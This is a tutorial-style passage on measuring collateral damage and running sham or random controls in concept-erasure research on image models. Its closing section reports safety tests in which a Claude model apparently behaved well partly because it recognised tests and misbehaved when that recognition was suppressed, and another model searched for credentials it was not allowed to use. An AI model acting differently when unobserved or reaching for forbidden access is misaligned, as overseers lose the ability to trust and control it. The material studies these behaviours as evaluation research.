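Even a perfect intervention must change a picture that contains the target, so a similarity score for the whole picture mixes the intended change with any damage. If the target has a clear location, a mask can separate the two.

Shi and colleagues do this for pictures of two celebrities, one to erase and one to keep. They use only prompts for which a classifier recognises both people in the original model's picture with at least 99% confidence. A face detector then finds the target, and a segmentation network traces the outline of the face. If $M$ is 1 inside that outline and 0 outside, the score is

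$$\text{LPIPS}_u = \text{LPIPS}\big(x \odot (1-M),\; y \odot (1-M)\big)$$

Multiplying both pictures by the mask blacks out the target's face, so only differences elsewhere count. By this measure, the paper's intervention, NLCE, changes the rest of the picture less than Safe Latent Diffusion, which steers each generation away from the target. It also beats GLoCE, an intervention designed to act only where the target appears, for two of the three celebrities. However, the first of NLCE's three stages gave the best masked score when used alone, even though it left the target recognisable, so an intervention that does too little can still score well.

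The formula has two further weaknesses. First, LPIPS averages over the masked area, which is black in both pictures and adds almost nothing to the distance. If the mask covers 40% of the picture and the rest differs by 0.20, the score is only about 0.12. Dividing the score by the unmasked share, here 0.6, roughly corrects this and makes pictures with large and small masks comparable. Second, the mask covers only the face. If a woman with long hair replaces Elon Musk, her hair and clothes count as damage, although a natural replacement would need them. A fairer mask would cover the area that the whole person occupies in either picture.

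A style covers the whole picture, so no mask can isolate it. Removing Van Gogh's brushwork changes the texture almost everywhere, which makes pixel error and SSIM nearly useless even if the village and the sky stay where they were. Kim and colleagues therefore use SSIM for nudity, where the layout should not move, and DINO similarity for style. On prompts for Van Gogh, a classifier finds his style in 59.7% of the original model's pictures. The results after four interventions were:

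| Intervention | Van Gogh's style found (%) | DINO similarity to the original (0–100) |
|---|---|---|
| SPM | 7.0 | 87.3 |
| PAIR | 1.0 | 83.6 |
| RECE | 2.3 | 82.9 |
| ESD | 0.7 | 74.3 |

PAIR and ESD remove the style about equally well, but ESD's images differ more from the originals, so ESD probably changes more of the subject or the layout. The comparison somewhat favours PAIR, because Kim and colleagues selected its training pairs (images with and without the target) using the same measures they later used for the test (SSIM for nudity and DINO for style).

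They also found that SSIM and LPIPS were almost perfectly correlated in their nudity tests (r = −0.98), and took this as support for SSIM. The correlation shows that the choice between the two hardly mattered in those tests. But both metrics compare images position by position, so a harmless shift in layout can register as damage on either one.

DINO responds to style to some extent, so even a flawless removal would score below 100. To estimate how far below, a tester can run the original model on "a village at night in the style of Van Gogh" and "a village at night" with the same seed, then measure the DINO similarity between the two images. This estimate is rough because changing the prompt may also move the village.

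## Measure preservation without paired images

Most papers on concept erasure report at least one score that measures whether the changed model's pictures are still good, even if they differ from the original model's. A dog in a new pose, for example, doesn't lower this score. The tester doesn't need a matching picture for every seed, but still needs the original model's score as a baseline.

### Classifiers and question answering

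The simplest score is the share of pictures in which a classifier finds the concept the prompt asked for. EMMA's retention results use this score. Kim and Qi call the same calculation the erasure success rate when the prompts name the target, although a lower rate then means better erasure.

The result depends heavily on the classifier. *Concept Acupuncturist* (Xiahou, Qin and colleagues, 2026) scored the same pictures with a trained detector for Van Gogh's style and with CLIP, which classified each picture as closer to "van gogh style" or to an empty label. On pictures generated in one step by the unmodified SDXL-Turbo, a fast version of Stable Diffusion, the detector found the style in 42% and CLIP in 89%. CLIP had only one real label to choose from, which probably explains much of the gap.

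A classifier may also fail on images from a new model. *Differential Vector Erasure* (Zhang, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) applied a style classifier to images from Flux.1-dev, a newer image model. Van Gogh was never the classifier's top prediction, even before any intervention, so a test based on that prediction could not have detected a loss of Van Gogh's style.

Visual question answering checks more of the prompt. Amara and colleagues used a version called Gecko, in which a language model turns the prompt into questions and a multimodal model answers them from the picture. The score is the percentage of correct answers. They scored 6,246 pictures after erasing "goat", "goldfish", "cat" or Van Gogh. On prompts without the erased concept, the original model scored 77.6, UCE 74.3, AdvUnlearn 68.6 and MACE 67.9. All three drops were statistically significant.

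Looking at the answers separately helps show what the intervention damaged. For prompts about lookalikes, questions about whether an object was present scored 89.0 with the original model, 83.1 with AdvUnlearn, 80.3 with UCE and 67.1 with MACE. AdvUnlearn scores higher than UCE here but lower overall, so it may keep the object more often but lose other parts of the scene. This is only weak evidence, because the two results cover different prompts.

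Averaging the answers can understate a serious failure. After MACE erased "cat", a prompt for a tiger on a rocky outcrop produced the landscape without the tiger, but the image still received credit for the mountains and the sky.

### The CLIP image-text score

The CLIP score compares a picture with its whole prompt. If $f(x)$ is CLIP's vector for the picture and $g(p)$ its vector for the text, then

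$$\text{CLIP score}(x,p) = 100\,\max\big(\cos(f(x), g(p)),\,0\big)$$

Some papers multiply by 2.5 instead of 100, so the scale needs checking before any comparison.

Images that match their captions well score far below 100. In *Erasing Without Collateral Damage* (Upman, Jain and Gowda, 2026), images generated from Snoopy prompts score 28.5 with unmodified Stable Diffusion and 19.4 after an intervention that removes him. Losing the subject lowers the score by about nine points. If 5% of the images in a set lost their subjects this way, the average score would fall by only about 0.45.

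The captions usually come from COCO, and most have little to do with the target. *Beyond Text Prompts* therefore treats this average as a measure of general usability that misses damage to related concepts. Fuchi and Takagi found that their scores for prompt-following and realism, which serve the same purposes as CLIP score and FID, stayed close to 1 for every object-erasure method except one. Such scores can help identify a broken model but are of little use for ranking the others.

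CLIP score is also a poor measure of image quality, since an image of a five-legged tiger still matches "a tiger". It often fails to detect swapped attributes, because an image of a brown chair and a blue dog contains nearly everything in the prompt "a blue chair and a brown dog".

### Human and learned quality ratings

People can rate a picture's quality without seeing the original model's version, and a network trained on such ratings can do the same for thousands of pictures. Amara and colleagues get their distortion scores from one such network, RAHF, which also scores visual appeal.

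After AdvUnlearn erased "lock", the distortion score for related concepts fell from 85.2 to 66.2, but visual appeal stayed at about 77, so measuring appeal alone would have shown no damage. Amara and colleagues did not use these ratings for artists' styles because the network had not learned to assess style.

Image quality and prompt-following can also differ, so raters need a separate question about each. In the same team's user study, people's preference for the original model over UCE was weaker when they judged which picture fitted the text than when they judged picture quality.

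### FID

FID (Fréchet Inception Distance) compares two whole sets of pictures. A network called Inception turns each picture into 2,048 numbers. The calculation takes the mean $\mu$ and covariance matrix $\Sigma$ of these numbers in the reference set $r$ and the generated set $g$:

$$\text{FID} = \|\mu_r - \mu_g\|^2 + \operatorname{Tr}\big(\Sigma_r + \Sigma_g - 2(\Sigma_r\Sigma_g)^{1/2}\big)$$

Lower scores are better, and two sets with the same mean and covariance score 0. With a single feature, the formula reduces to $(\mu_r-\mu_g)^2 + (\sigma_r-\sigma_g)^2$, where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation. If the reference set has a mean of 5 and a standard deviation of 2, a generated set with a mean of 6 and the same standard deviation scores 1. A generated set with a mean of 5 and a standard deviation of 1 also scores 1, so the score alone doesn't show whether the pictures have shifted or become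 less varied.

FID also doesn't measure whether images match their prompts. If a model generated bicycles when asked for dogs and dogs when asked for bicycles, the set of images could stay the same, and so would its FID.

### FID can improve while concepts disappear

In EMMA, ESD improves FID in three domains while the model loses concepts similar to the target:

| Domain | FID, original | FID, ESD | Similar concepts retained, original (%) | Similar concepts retained, ESD (%) |
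|---|---|---|---|---|
| Objects | 42.85 | 34.81 | 94.5 | 74.6 |
| Celebrities | 130.03 | 84.20 | 82.2 | 68.6 |
| Art styles | 111.10 | 86.44 | 68.7 | 20.0 |

For art styles, ESD has the best FID of the four interventions on Stable Diffusion 1.4 and the worst retention.

The likely cause is the choice of pictures. Wei and colleagues used 40,504 COCO photographs as the reference set and generated the other set from both target and non-target prompts. For each object, 31 prompts are meant to elicit the target and 20 are meant to elicit something else. If all prompts were used equally, about 60% of the generated pictures came from prompts whose results the intervention was supposed to change.

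COCO's photographs often show several objects, so a lone cat or a celebrity portrait is unlike most of them, however well the model draws it. If an intervention replaces the cat with an ordinary scene, the generated set can move closer to COCO even as the model loses the ability to draw other animals. The original model's scores support this explanation. It gets 42.85 on objects and 130.03 on celebrities, and much of that gap must come from the subjects of the pictures.

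The choice of replacement may also affect FID. MACE redirects objects to "sky" and scores 43.90, while UCE redirects them to a broader word such as "animal" and scores 34.64. EMMA doesn't report FID separately for target and non-target prompts, so its results can't confirm either explanation. They also only weakly support Wei and colleagues' conclusion that most interventions maintain image quality.

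FID can also improve while other preservation measures worsen when the generated pictures come from COCO captions alone. When Differential Vector Erasure removes three objects at once from Flux, FID improves from 115.27 to 106.94, but accuracy on other objects falls from 88.3% to 71.7% and the CLIP score from 30.85 to 29.33.

### FID depends on the number of pictures

Those FID scores above 100, which seem very poor for a modern image model, come from only 480 captions. On 10,000 captions, Zhang and colleagues report an FID of 21.32 for the same unmodified model. Its CLIP score is almost identical in the two tests, at 30.85 and 30.87.

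CLIP score is an average over pictures, so a small sample makes it noisier but doesn't bias it. FID requires estimating a covariance matrix with about two million distinct entries. With 480 pictures, the estimate can show variation in at most 479 of the 2,048 possible directions. The estimates then differ even between two samples from the same model, which makes FID too high.

The 10,000-caption result comes from an earlier paper, so other settings may account for part of the gap. *Concept Acupuncturist* allows a comparison within a single team's work. Its nudity intervention has an FID of 36 to 39 in the main test, with five images per prompt, and 89.8 in a later test with one image per prompt, though other settings may differ here too.

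FID scores are comparable only if the number of images, the captions, the reference set and the software are the same. A tester can estimate the remaining noise by running the original model several times with different seeds. If the original model's FID varies by three points between runs, a two-point improvement after an intervention is within the noise.

### Real photographs or the original model's pictures

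FID against real photographs measures realism, or at least similarity to those photographs. The original model already has a nonzero FID, and an intervention can lower it.

FID computed against the original model's pictures measures how much an intervention changes the model's output. *TRCE* (2025), which proposes an intervention against harmful content, uses FID this way to compare 3,000 pictures from the changed model with the original model's pictures for COCO captions. An intervention that improved the pictures would therefore score worse than one that left them unchanged.

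FID also gives good scores to interventions that do nothing. In Xiahou and colleagues' one-step tests, ESD has an average FID of 0.61, far better than any other intervention. But the target is absent from 17.2% of its pictures, compared with 17.8% for the unmodified model.

FID also depends on the seeds. If the original and modified models use the same seeds and the intervention changes nothing, the two sets of images are identical and FID is 0, even with very few images. With new seeds, a small sample gives a high FID even when the model is unchanged. Both measurements are called "FID", so a paper needs to report the reference set and the seeds.

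### CARE's test of individual concepts

A separate FID for each control concept avoids some of the problems of a general average. Upman and colleagues use this approach to test CARE, an intervention that shares only its name with the CARE score for co-occurring concepts. CARE uses a small bank of concepts to keep, and works out which part of the target's cross-attention value it can remove without affecting them. The paper's tests are:

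| Category | Erased | Probes |
|---|---|---|
| Characters | Snoopy; Snoopy and Mickey; Snoopy, Mickey and Spongebob | Pikachu, dog, legislator, and any of the three characters not erased |
| Art styles | Van Gogh, Picasso or Monet | The other two, Andy Warhol and Caravaggio |
| Celebrities | Bruce Lee, Marilyn Monroe or Melania Trump | The other two, Anne Hathaway and Tom Cruise |

CLIP score measures whether the target is gone, and FID measures how much the pictures of each probe concept have changed. The paper doesn't name the reference set for FID, but the low scores suggest that it is the original model's pictures, generated with the same seeds. For example, one probe has an FID of only 4.09 in a small test that apparently used 150 pictures per concept.

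When Upman and colleagues erase a single target, CARE has a lower FID than AdaVD, the earlier intervention it builds on, for 27 of 29 combinations of target and probe. This is decent evidence that CARE better preserves these characters, painters and faces, most of which are near controls. However, the 29 results come from only seven targets. The AdaVD figures are copied from earlier results, so a lead such as 4.36 against 4.46 could come from different software. The probes include no mixed prompts or everyday scenes, so they can't show that CARE preserves non-target concepts in general.

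The paper's supplementary results also include CLIP scores for the probes. With Snoopy erased, they contradict the FID scores:

| Probe | CLIP score, original | CLIP score, AdaVD | CLIP score, CARE | FID, AdaVD | FID, CARE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mickey | 26.50 | 26.53 | 23.92 | 5.72 | 4.43 |
| Spongebob | 27.30 | 27.25 | 22.74 | 8.56 | 7.42 |
| Pikachu | 27.41 | 27.40 | 25.86 | 5.79 | 4.74 |
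| Dog | 24.27 | 24.27 | 24.24 | 2.32 | 1.95 |
| Legislator | 23.73 | 23.77 | 22.14 | 6.07 | 5.32 |

CARE preserves all five concepts better than AdaVD by FID. But AdaVD leaves their CLIP scores almost unchanged, while CARE lowers Spongebob's by 4.6 points, half of Snoopy's drop when Snoopy is the target. FID may be missing real damage, or the table may contain an error, because Spongebob's CLIP score is back at 27.24 when CARE erases both Snoopy and Mickey, with almost the same FID as before. Upman and colleagues treat these CLIP scores as secondary and don't discuss the conflict. Inspecting the Spongebob pictures would probably show which explanation is right.

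### Scores from inside the model

Some researchers measure preservation in the model's activations instead of its pictures. Xiahou and colleagues' Feature Overlap score uses a sparse autoencoder on the cross-attention block most associated with the target. They list the 20 most active features before and after the intervention and find the share that appears on both lists. If $r_c$ is that share for prompts with the target and $r_{\neg c}$ the share for other prompts, then

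$$\text{FO} = \frac{(1-r_c) + r_{\neg c}}{2}$$

A companion score, FAC, replaces the two shares with the cosine similarity between average activations before and after. The averages over four targets are:

| Intervention | FO | FAC |
|---|---|---|
| Concept Acupuncturist | 0.90 | 0.96 |
| ESD | 0.76 | 0.73 |
| ConceptPrune, which removes neurons | 0.58 | 0.60 |
| UCE | 0.57 | 0.53 |

A score near 0.5 is ambiguous because both an untouched model ($r_c = r_{\neg c} = 1$) and a model in which every leading feature has changed ($r_c = r_{\neg c} = 0$) score 0.5. Xiahou and colleagues interpret UCE's result as a weak intervention with little effect on other concepts, but the combined score is equally consistent with widespread disruption. Reporting $r_c$ and $r_{\neg c}$ separately would distinguish the two.

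These scores are not independent of Concept Acupuncturist, which uses a sparse autoencoder to choose features in one block, reverses their activity, and trains the block to reproduce the result. On other prompts, it trains the block to keep its original output. The scores measure the features of that same block, so a high score shows that the training did what it was designed to do there. Xiahou and colleagues acknowledge that the scores may favour methods based on sparse autoencoders, and present the scores as a supplement to tests of the images.

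Concept Acupuncturist does less well when judged by its pictures. On non-target prompts, its average FID with one-step generation is 29.8, worse than UCE's 21.2, although it also erases much more than UCE does. For "parachute", it scores 0.85 on FO and 0.95 on FAC, but more than half of its pictures still contain a parachute. ESD scores even higher, 0.93 and 0.97, but its pictures for those prompts are abstract and cartoonish. A fairer internal test would use a block that the intervention did not train on and check whether the scores predict visible damage.

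### Loss of diversity

If a model draws only spaniels when asked for a dog, a classifier can still mark every image as correct. The model's CLIP score could even rise if CLIP recognises spaniels easily.

FID is a poor substitute for a diversity test. *FADE* (2025), an erasure paper unrelated to the metric of that name, uses FID on 30,000 captions to assess both quality and diversity. But most of the variety in such a set comes from the captions. If the model generates one image per caption, FID barely detects whether a second seed would produce the same image. *Differential Vector Erasure* states in its abstract that the intervention preserves diversity, but its main experiments include no separate measure of it.

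A direct test of variety measures $D_{\text{seed}}$, the average distance between pictures of the same prompt from different seeds, for both models. The distance can be LPIPS or based on DINO. Dividing the changed model's value by the original's shows how much variety remains. If the average distance falls from 0.60 to 0.30, the ratio is 0.5. Broken pictures can also differ a lot from one another, so a high ratio indicates preservation only if the pictures still show what the prompt requested.

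### Shifts in the people depicted

An intervention on an unrelated object can change who appears when a prompt just says "a person". Wei and colleagues test this with sets of prompts such as "a person walking down a street while holding an umbrella", and the same sentence with "a man" or "a woman". Their bias score is

$$B = \operatorname*{mean}_i\big[\text{sim}(n_i, r_i) - \text{sim}(n_i, a_i)\big]$$

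where $n_i$ is a picture from the neutral prompt, $r_i$ one from the reference group and $a_i$ one from the other group. The reference groups are men for gender and White people for ethnicity. A positive score means that the neutral pictures look more like the reference group.

Measured with CLIP similarity, the original model's gender score is 0.005. It rises to 0.014 after ESD erases objects and also rises in the other four domains. Wei and colleagues write that ESD consistently amplifies ethnic bias as well, but their table contradicts this, since the scores for Black and Asian people are level with or lower than the original model's in all five domains.

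The gender result also depends on the similarity measure. With SSIM, the original model scores 0.051 and ESD scores between 0.046 and 0.052, so the increase disappears. SSIM compares layout, which has little to do with gender, so CLIP is probably the better choice, though CLIP similarity also depends on clothes and background.

A lower bias score can be a sign of damage. If the words "man" and "woman" have less effect on a model's output, all three prompts will give similar pictures and the score will approach zero. FMN moves the scores towards zero in every domain, which Wei and colleagues describe as mitigation, but it also makes the model worse at drawing random objects.

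Counting is easier to interpret. Raters can label the apparent gender and ethnicity of each person in the neutral pictures without knowing which model made each picture. If 60 of 100 people look male before the intervention and 80 do afterwards, the share has risen by 20 percentage points. Appearance is an uncertain guide to either attribute, so raters need an "unclear" option.

### Which measure detects which failure

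| Measure | Failure it detects | Failure it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Concept classifier | The requested concept is missing | Distortions, wrong details, concepts outside its list |
| Question answering | Missing objects, wrong colours or counts | Poor image quality |
| CLIP score on general captions | Pictures that broadly stop matching their prompts | Loss of a few concepts, swapped attributes |
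| Human or learned quality ratings | Distortions and ugly pictures | A good picture of the wrong thing |
| FID against photographs | A broad collapse in realism | Lost concepts, pictures that don't fit their prompts |
| FID against the original model's pictures | A broad change in the outputs | Loss of a few concepts |
| FID for each control concept | A change in that concept | Damage to concepts not on the list |
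| Feature overlap inside the model | Changed features in the measured block | Damage elsewhere, visible distortions |
| Distance between seeds | Repetitive pictures | Broken pictures that vary |
| Counts of people by apparent group | A shift in who appears | Stereotyped roles or settings |

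## Run sham and random interventions for comparison

Control prompts can show that an intervention preserved other concepts, but not why it suppressed its target. Suppose a researcher computes a direction from prompts about cats and subtracts it from an image model's activations. The share of pictures with a cat falls from 95% to 20%, while the share with a bicycle stays at 93%. The researcher then repeats the test with ten random directions, subtracting each one separately at the same strength. The cat share falls to 24% on average, and the bicycle share again stays at 93%. Cats are easier to disrupt than bicycles, so the first result doesn't show that the direction represents cats.

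If $S(v)$ is the suppression from direction $v$ and $r_1,\dots,r_n$ are the random directions, the part of the effect that is specific to $v$ is

$$S(v) - \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} S(r_i) = 0.75 - 0.71 = 0.04$$

A provider that only wants to remove the cats could still use this intervention, but the researcher can't claim to have found how the model represents cats.

### What each comparison rules out

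| Comparison | What it keeps the same | Explanation it rules out |
|---|---|---|
| Random direction | Size of the change to the activations | Any push of this size removes the target |
| Random feature with similar activity | Number of features, their activity, the multiplier | Disabling any active feature removes the target |
| Direction from shuffled labels | The prompts and the calculation | The calculation yields a disruptive direction whatever the labels |
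| Fine-tuning on neutral data | Training steps, learning rate, trainable weights | Any further training removes the target |
| Sparse autoencoder with every feature left on | The autoencoder and its place in the model | Imperfect reconstruction removes the target |

All five can go wrong by disturbing the model too little, which makes the real intervention look more special than it is.

Giving a random direction the same length as the real one may not make the comparison fair, because under CASteer's rule the amount subtracted depends on how far the activation already points along $v$. In a block with 1,280 numbers per patch, the cosine between a random direction and an activation typically has a magnitude of about $1/\sqrt{1280}$, or 0.03. Half the time the cosine is negative, and the rule subtracts nothing. If the cat direction has a cosine of 0.3 with the activations for a cat, the real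 intervention removes about ten times as much as the random one. Recording the size of the real change at every patch and applying a random change of the same size corrects this. A steering study of 67 language-model behaviours, covered in the next section, found almost no effect from random directions. Such a result is most informative when the sizes match.

Activations also vary far more along some directions than others, and a random direction mostly misses the ones the model uses. A harder test is to use the difference between the activations for two prompts unrelated to the target, such as "a red door" and "a blue door", scaled to the same size as the original intervention.

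Disabling a random feature is also a poor control, because it would usually do nothing. The autoencoders that Cywiński and Deja trained have 20,480 features, of which about 32 are active on a patch, so a feature picked at random would be silent on 99.8% of patches on average. The control feature should be about as active on cat prompts as the real one, but equally active on prompts without cats. It should also use the same multiplier, which was −30 for cats.

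Randomly chosen features may carry some information about the target. Cywiński and Deja found that a simple classifier could recognise objects from a few randomly chosen features much better than chance. So if intervening on a random feature has an effect, that doesn't prove the effect came only from general disturbance to the model.

Shuffling labels can accidentally recreate the target direction. Suppose the prompts in each pair differ only by "cat", and their difference vector is $m + e_i$, where $m$ is the shared cat direction and $e_i$ is specific to the pair. Randomly swapping labels reverses the sign of some of these vectors. If exactly half are reversed, $m$ cancels. Otherwise some of $m$ remains, and scaling the result to length one can make that remainder large again. The steering study *SteerScope* also uses a shuffled-label control.

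A neutral version of fine-tuning can also leave the model almost unchanged. Setting $\eta = -1$ in ESD's formula makes the training target $\epsilon^*(z_t, c)$, which the network already predicts, so the weights barely move. UCE with nothing to erase returns the original weights exactly. A more informative control is to run the full procedure on an unrelated name, such as "umbrella", and then test the model on cats. Runs with the same number of steps can still change the weights by different amounts, so the results should report the size of the weight change.

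### The autoencoder changes the picture by itself

A sparse autoencoder reproduces an activation $x$ only approximately. Call its reconstruction $\hat x$ and the error $e = x - \hat x$. If $\hat x_{\text{off}}$ is the reconstruction with the target's features switched off, passing it on changes the activation by

$$\hat x_{\text{off}} - x = (\hat x_{\text{off}} - \hat x) - e$$

The term in brackets is the effect of the features. The other term is the autoencoder's error, which is present even when every feature stays on and recurs at each denoising step. In the two autoencoders that Cywiński and Deja use, this error accounts for 18.1% and 19.8% of the variance in the activations.

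The sham intervention passes activations through the autoencoder but leaves all the features on. Suppose the original model draws a cat 95% of the time, the sham 60% and the real intervention 10%. Turning off the features accounts for 50 points of the drop, and the autoencoder accounts for the other 35. Control images need the same three-way comparison, because the autoencoder may also cause much of the collateral damage.

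Cywiński and Deja avoid the problem by adding $e$ back, which leaves only the term in brackets. With the features left on, the model should then reproduce its original picture apart from rounding error, so the sham becomes a check for bugs. However, $e$ may contain part of the cat, which disabling features can't remove.

### Control tasks and amnesic probing

Research on language used similar comparisons earlier. A probe is a small classifier that predicts a property, such as a word's part of speech, from a model's activations. High accuracy may mean that the activations contain the property, or that the probe learned the task by itself. In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (2019), Hewitt and Liang used a control task to distinguish these explanations. They gave every word a random label that stayed the same wherever the word appeared, so a probe could succeed only by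 memorising. They defined selectivity as accuracy on the real task minus accuracy on the control task, which differs from the selectivity of an intervention. A probe that scores 97% on the real task has a selectivity of 27 points if it scores 70% on the control task, but only 5 points if it scores 92%.

Many popular probes were not selective. In the early language model ELMo, probes on the first layer were slightly more accurate on parts of speech, but those on the second were much more selective, which accuracy alone would not have shown.

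Later researchers disagreed about the remedy. Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, argued for using the most accurate probe available, because it gives the best estimate of how much information the activations contain. Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, measured both a probe's accuracy and the effort needed to reach it. Their results agreed with those from control tasks and were more stable.

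A probe can find information that the model never uses. In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2021) therefore removed the information and measured how much worse the language model BERT became at predicting words. They trained a linear probe to find a property, deleted the directions the probe relied on, and repeated this until no linear probe could find the property. This can delete hundreds of directions, which would hurt almost any model, so they also deleted the same number of random directions for comparison. In another control, they gave the model the missing labels to see whether its performance recovered. They found that a probe's accuracy on a property was a poor guide to how much the model depended on it.

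In *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE*, Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer (2025) showed that mean projection and LEACE remove the target information with fewer unrelated changes to the activations than the deletion procedure. A random control can reveal unrelated changes, but a more precise intervention reduces the need to correct for them.

### Remove A, then remove B

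The crossed design uses two real interventions as controls for each other. The tester removes cats and measures both cats and bicycles, then removes bicycles and measures both again. Suppose the original model draws each correctly 95% of the time:

| | Cats drawn (%) | Bicycles drawn (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Remove cats | 5 | 90 |
| Remove bicycles | 88 | 6 |

The top row alone could mean either that the intervention is specific to cats or that cats are fragile and disappear after any disturbance. If cats were merely fragile, the bottom row might be 12 and 89, because trying to remove bicycles would also destroy cats. The actual bottom row rules this out, since no single ranking of fragility can make cats weaker in one row and bicycles weaker in the other. Neuropsychologists call this pattern a double dissociation and use it to compare patients with opposite losses.

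A single number can summarise the table. If $y_{AB}$ is the score for B after removing A, then

$$C = \frac{(y_{AB} + y_{BA}) - (y_{AA} + y_{BB})}{2}$$

This gives 83.5 for the table and 4 for the fragile version. The four separate scores still belong beside it.

The UnlearnCanvas scores discussed earlier covered only the concepts that should stay. Cywiński and Deja also list scores for the targets, which makes a crossed comparison possible. These are the percentages of pictures in which a classifier still recognises the style or object:

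| Intervention | Removed | Styles recognised (%) | Objects recognised (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ESD | A style | 1.4 | 94.0 |
| ESD | An object | 44.2 | 7.9 |
| SalUn | A style | 13.7 | 95.1 |
| SalUn | An object | 99.6 | 13.1 |
| SAeUron | A style | 3.2 | 98.1 |
| SAeUron | An object | 76.8 | 15.8 |

When the target is a style, the styles column covers only that style, and when the target is an object, the objects column covers only that object. In its first row, ESD appears to remove almost nothing but its target, but when it removes an object, it also destroys more than half of the styles. SalUn shows a clear double dissociation, though it leaves more of each target than ESD does.

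SAeUron's rows also show how separate its style and object blocks are. Removing a style in its block barely affects objects, but removing an object in the other block also loses about a fifth of the styles. The results were similar when each block was disabled entirely. The style almost vanished without the style block, while objects were badly degraded but still visible without the object block. The evidence is therefore stronger for a separate style block than for a separate object block. However, Cywiński and Deja used a multiplier of −1 for every style and up to −30 for objects, so some of the damage to styles may come from the stronger intervention.

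The design is a harder test with two similar concepts, such as cats and dogs, than with a style and an object, which are easy to tell apart. In *SAEmnesia*, Cassano, Renzulli and colleagues (2026) extend it to a grid of pictures. They train an autoencoder to assign each concept to one feature, then remove buildings, bears and sandwiches in turn. Each disappears only when it is the target. Across 20 objects, the objects that weren't targeted survive in 91.4% of pictures, but Cassano and colleagues acknowledge that similar concepts still interfere with one another. A 20-by-20 table of removals against objects would show which pairs account for the losses.

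### Repeat the ablation with another autoencoder

A feature can pass all these tests and still be a product of one training run. Autoencoders trained on the same activations with different random seeds learn different features. *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds* (Li, 2026) tested whether removing corresponding features has the same effect across seeds. The study used two vision encoders, DINOv2 and SigLIP, which convert images into vectors but don't generate images.

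1. Train five autoencoders on one layer, each from its own seed.
2. Pair every feature in one autoencoder with a feature in another, so that the paired directions agree as closely as possible overall.
3. Subtract a sampled feature's contribution from every patch, run the remaining layers and record the change in the encoder's output, $\delta$.
4. Do the same with its match and record $\delta'$.
5. Compare the two changes over 500 images that played no part in training:

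$$\text{output error} = \frac{\sum\|\delta' - \delta\|^2}{\sum\|\delta\|^2}$$

A pair passes if the error is at most 0.25. A match that has the same effect at half the size barely passes, because $(1-0.5)^2 = 0.25$. Subtracting only the feature's contribution keeps reconstruction error out of the result.

| | DINOv2, layer 6 | SigLIP, layer 11 | DINOv2, layer 11, half as many features |
|---|---|---|---|
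| Matched pairs that pass (%) | 11.9 | 41.3 | 69.9 |
| Features that pass in all four other autoencoders (%) | 7.8 | 33.0 | 57.5 |
| Matches in autoencoders with random directions that pass (%) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Randomly reassigned matches that pass (%) | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The zeros show that the test isn't easy to pass by chance. The 70% is the best case and depends on the size of the autoencoder. With the usual 6,144 features on the same DINOv2 layer, only 40.5% of pairs passed, although Li had used that setting to develop the test.

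Similar directions don't guarantee similar effects. Li copied each autoencoder, kept its directions and shuffled the weights that determine when each feature becomes active. None of the 640 pairs passed, although their directions were identical. A cheaper check compares what the two features add at the edited layer:

$$\text{layer error} = 1 + r^2 - 2rc\rho$$

Here $c$ is the cosine between the directions, $\rho$ measures how much the features are active on the same patches, and $r$ is the ratio of their strengths. With identical directions and equal strengths, a $\rho$ of 0.8 gives an error of 0.4, which is too high. With a limit of 0.25, this check wrongly predicted the result of the output test for at most 1.3% of pairs. On DINOv2's layer 6, it took 0.01 seconds per pair instead of 1.08. But one pair that looked safe at the layer, with an error of 0.18, had an output error of 0.45 on a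 new set of images.

If disabling a feature removes Van Gogh's style, that result holds even if another autoencoder has no matching feature. But the broader claim that the model itself contains this particular feature then fails. Anyone making that claim should train at least one more autoencoder, disable the matching feature, and compare the suppression and collateral damage between the two autoencoders.

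The pass rates may not apply directly to concept erasure. Li sampled features at random, whereas an erasure method picks those most closely tied to the target, and these could be either more or less stable than a random sample. The test also requires nearly the same change across the whole output, which is stricter than checking whether both ablations remove Van Gogh. Li could name fewer than a tenth of the features using object labels, too few to show whether a feature that passes keeps its meaning.

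### Random features in a test of Claude

Developers of language models have used random controls in safety testing. Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card* (2025) examines whether the model behaves well partly because it recognises tests. The main experiment used 100 artificial scenarios that tempt the model to misbehave, for example by deleting incriminating files. Without steering, Claude Sonnet 4.5 said in over 80% of cases that the scenario looked like a test, and it never misbehaved.

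Anthropic then suppressed 14 directions that seemed related to recognising a test. Ten were autoencoder features, such as "fake or suspicious content", and four came from pairs of contrasting prompts. Suppressing each of the 14 reduced how often the model mentioned being tested. In some cases it also led to misbehaviour, at a rate of 8–9% for the strongest directions and mostly 0–5% for the others. As a control, Anthropic suppressed ten random features, scaled to the same size as the chosen features, and none of these led to any misbehaviour.

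This is good evidence that general disruption doesn't explain the misbehaviour. The evidence that it doesn't explain the drop in mentions of testing is weaker, because the random features also reduced those mentions, though by less. The random features matched the ten chosen features in size, but not the four contrast directions, whose sizes varied. They also could not rule out that a chosen direction mixes recognition of tests with ethical behaviour, a possibility Anthropic acknowledges.

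Ten random controls are also few. A single chosen direction that was no different from the random ones would still have the largest effect one time in 11. With 14 such directions, one of them would have the largest effect 14 times in 24, so the 8–9% means little by itself. It is more convincing that some chosen directions caused misbehaviour and no random ones did. If seven of the 14 had done so, the chance that all seven would be in the chosen group would be about 1%.

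A later replication suggests that random features may be too easy a comparison. According to the news site gentic.news, a team at the UK AI Security Institute tried the approach on GLM-5, an open model. Directions from unrelated contrasts, such as where a book sits on a shelf, changed the model's behaviour as much as directions about testing did. This account is second-hand, but the control is a sensible addition because it produces an irrelevant direction by the same procedure as the real one.

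Reversing the sign of the intervention is another useful comparison. In its April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic describes steering a feature for "unsafe and risky code" while the model was searching for login credentials it wasn't supposed to use. Suppressing the feature reduced the searches, and the model continued its task by ordinary means. Moderately strengthening the feature also reduced them, because the model more often refused to continue. Both interventions would look like suppression if the researchers counted only credential searches, so they also had to count refusals.

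## Check for unintended changes in a language model's text

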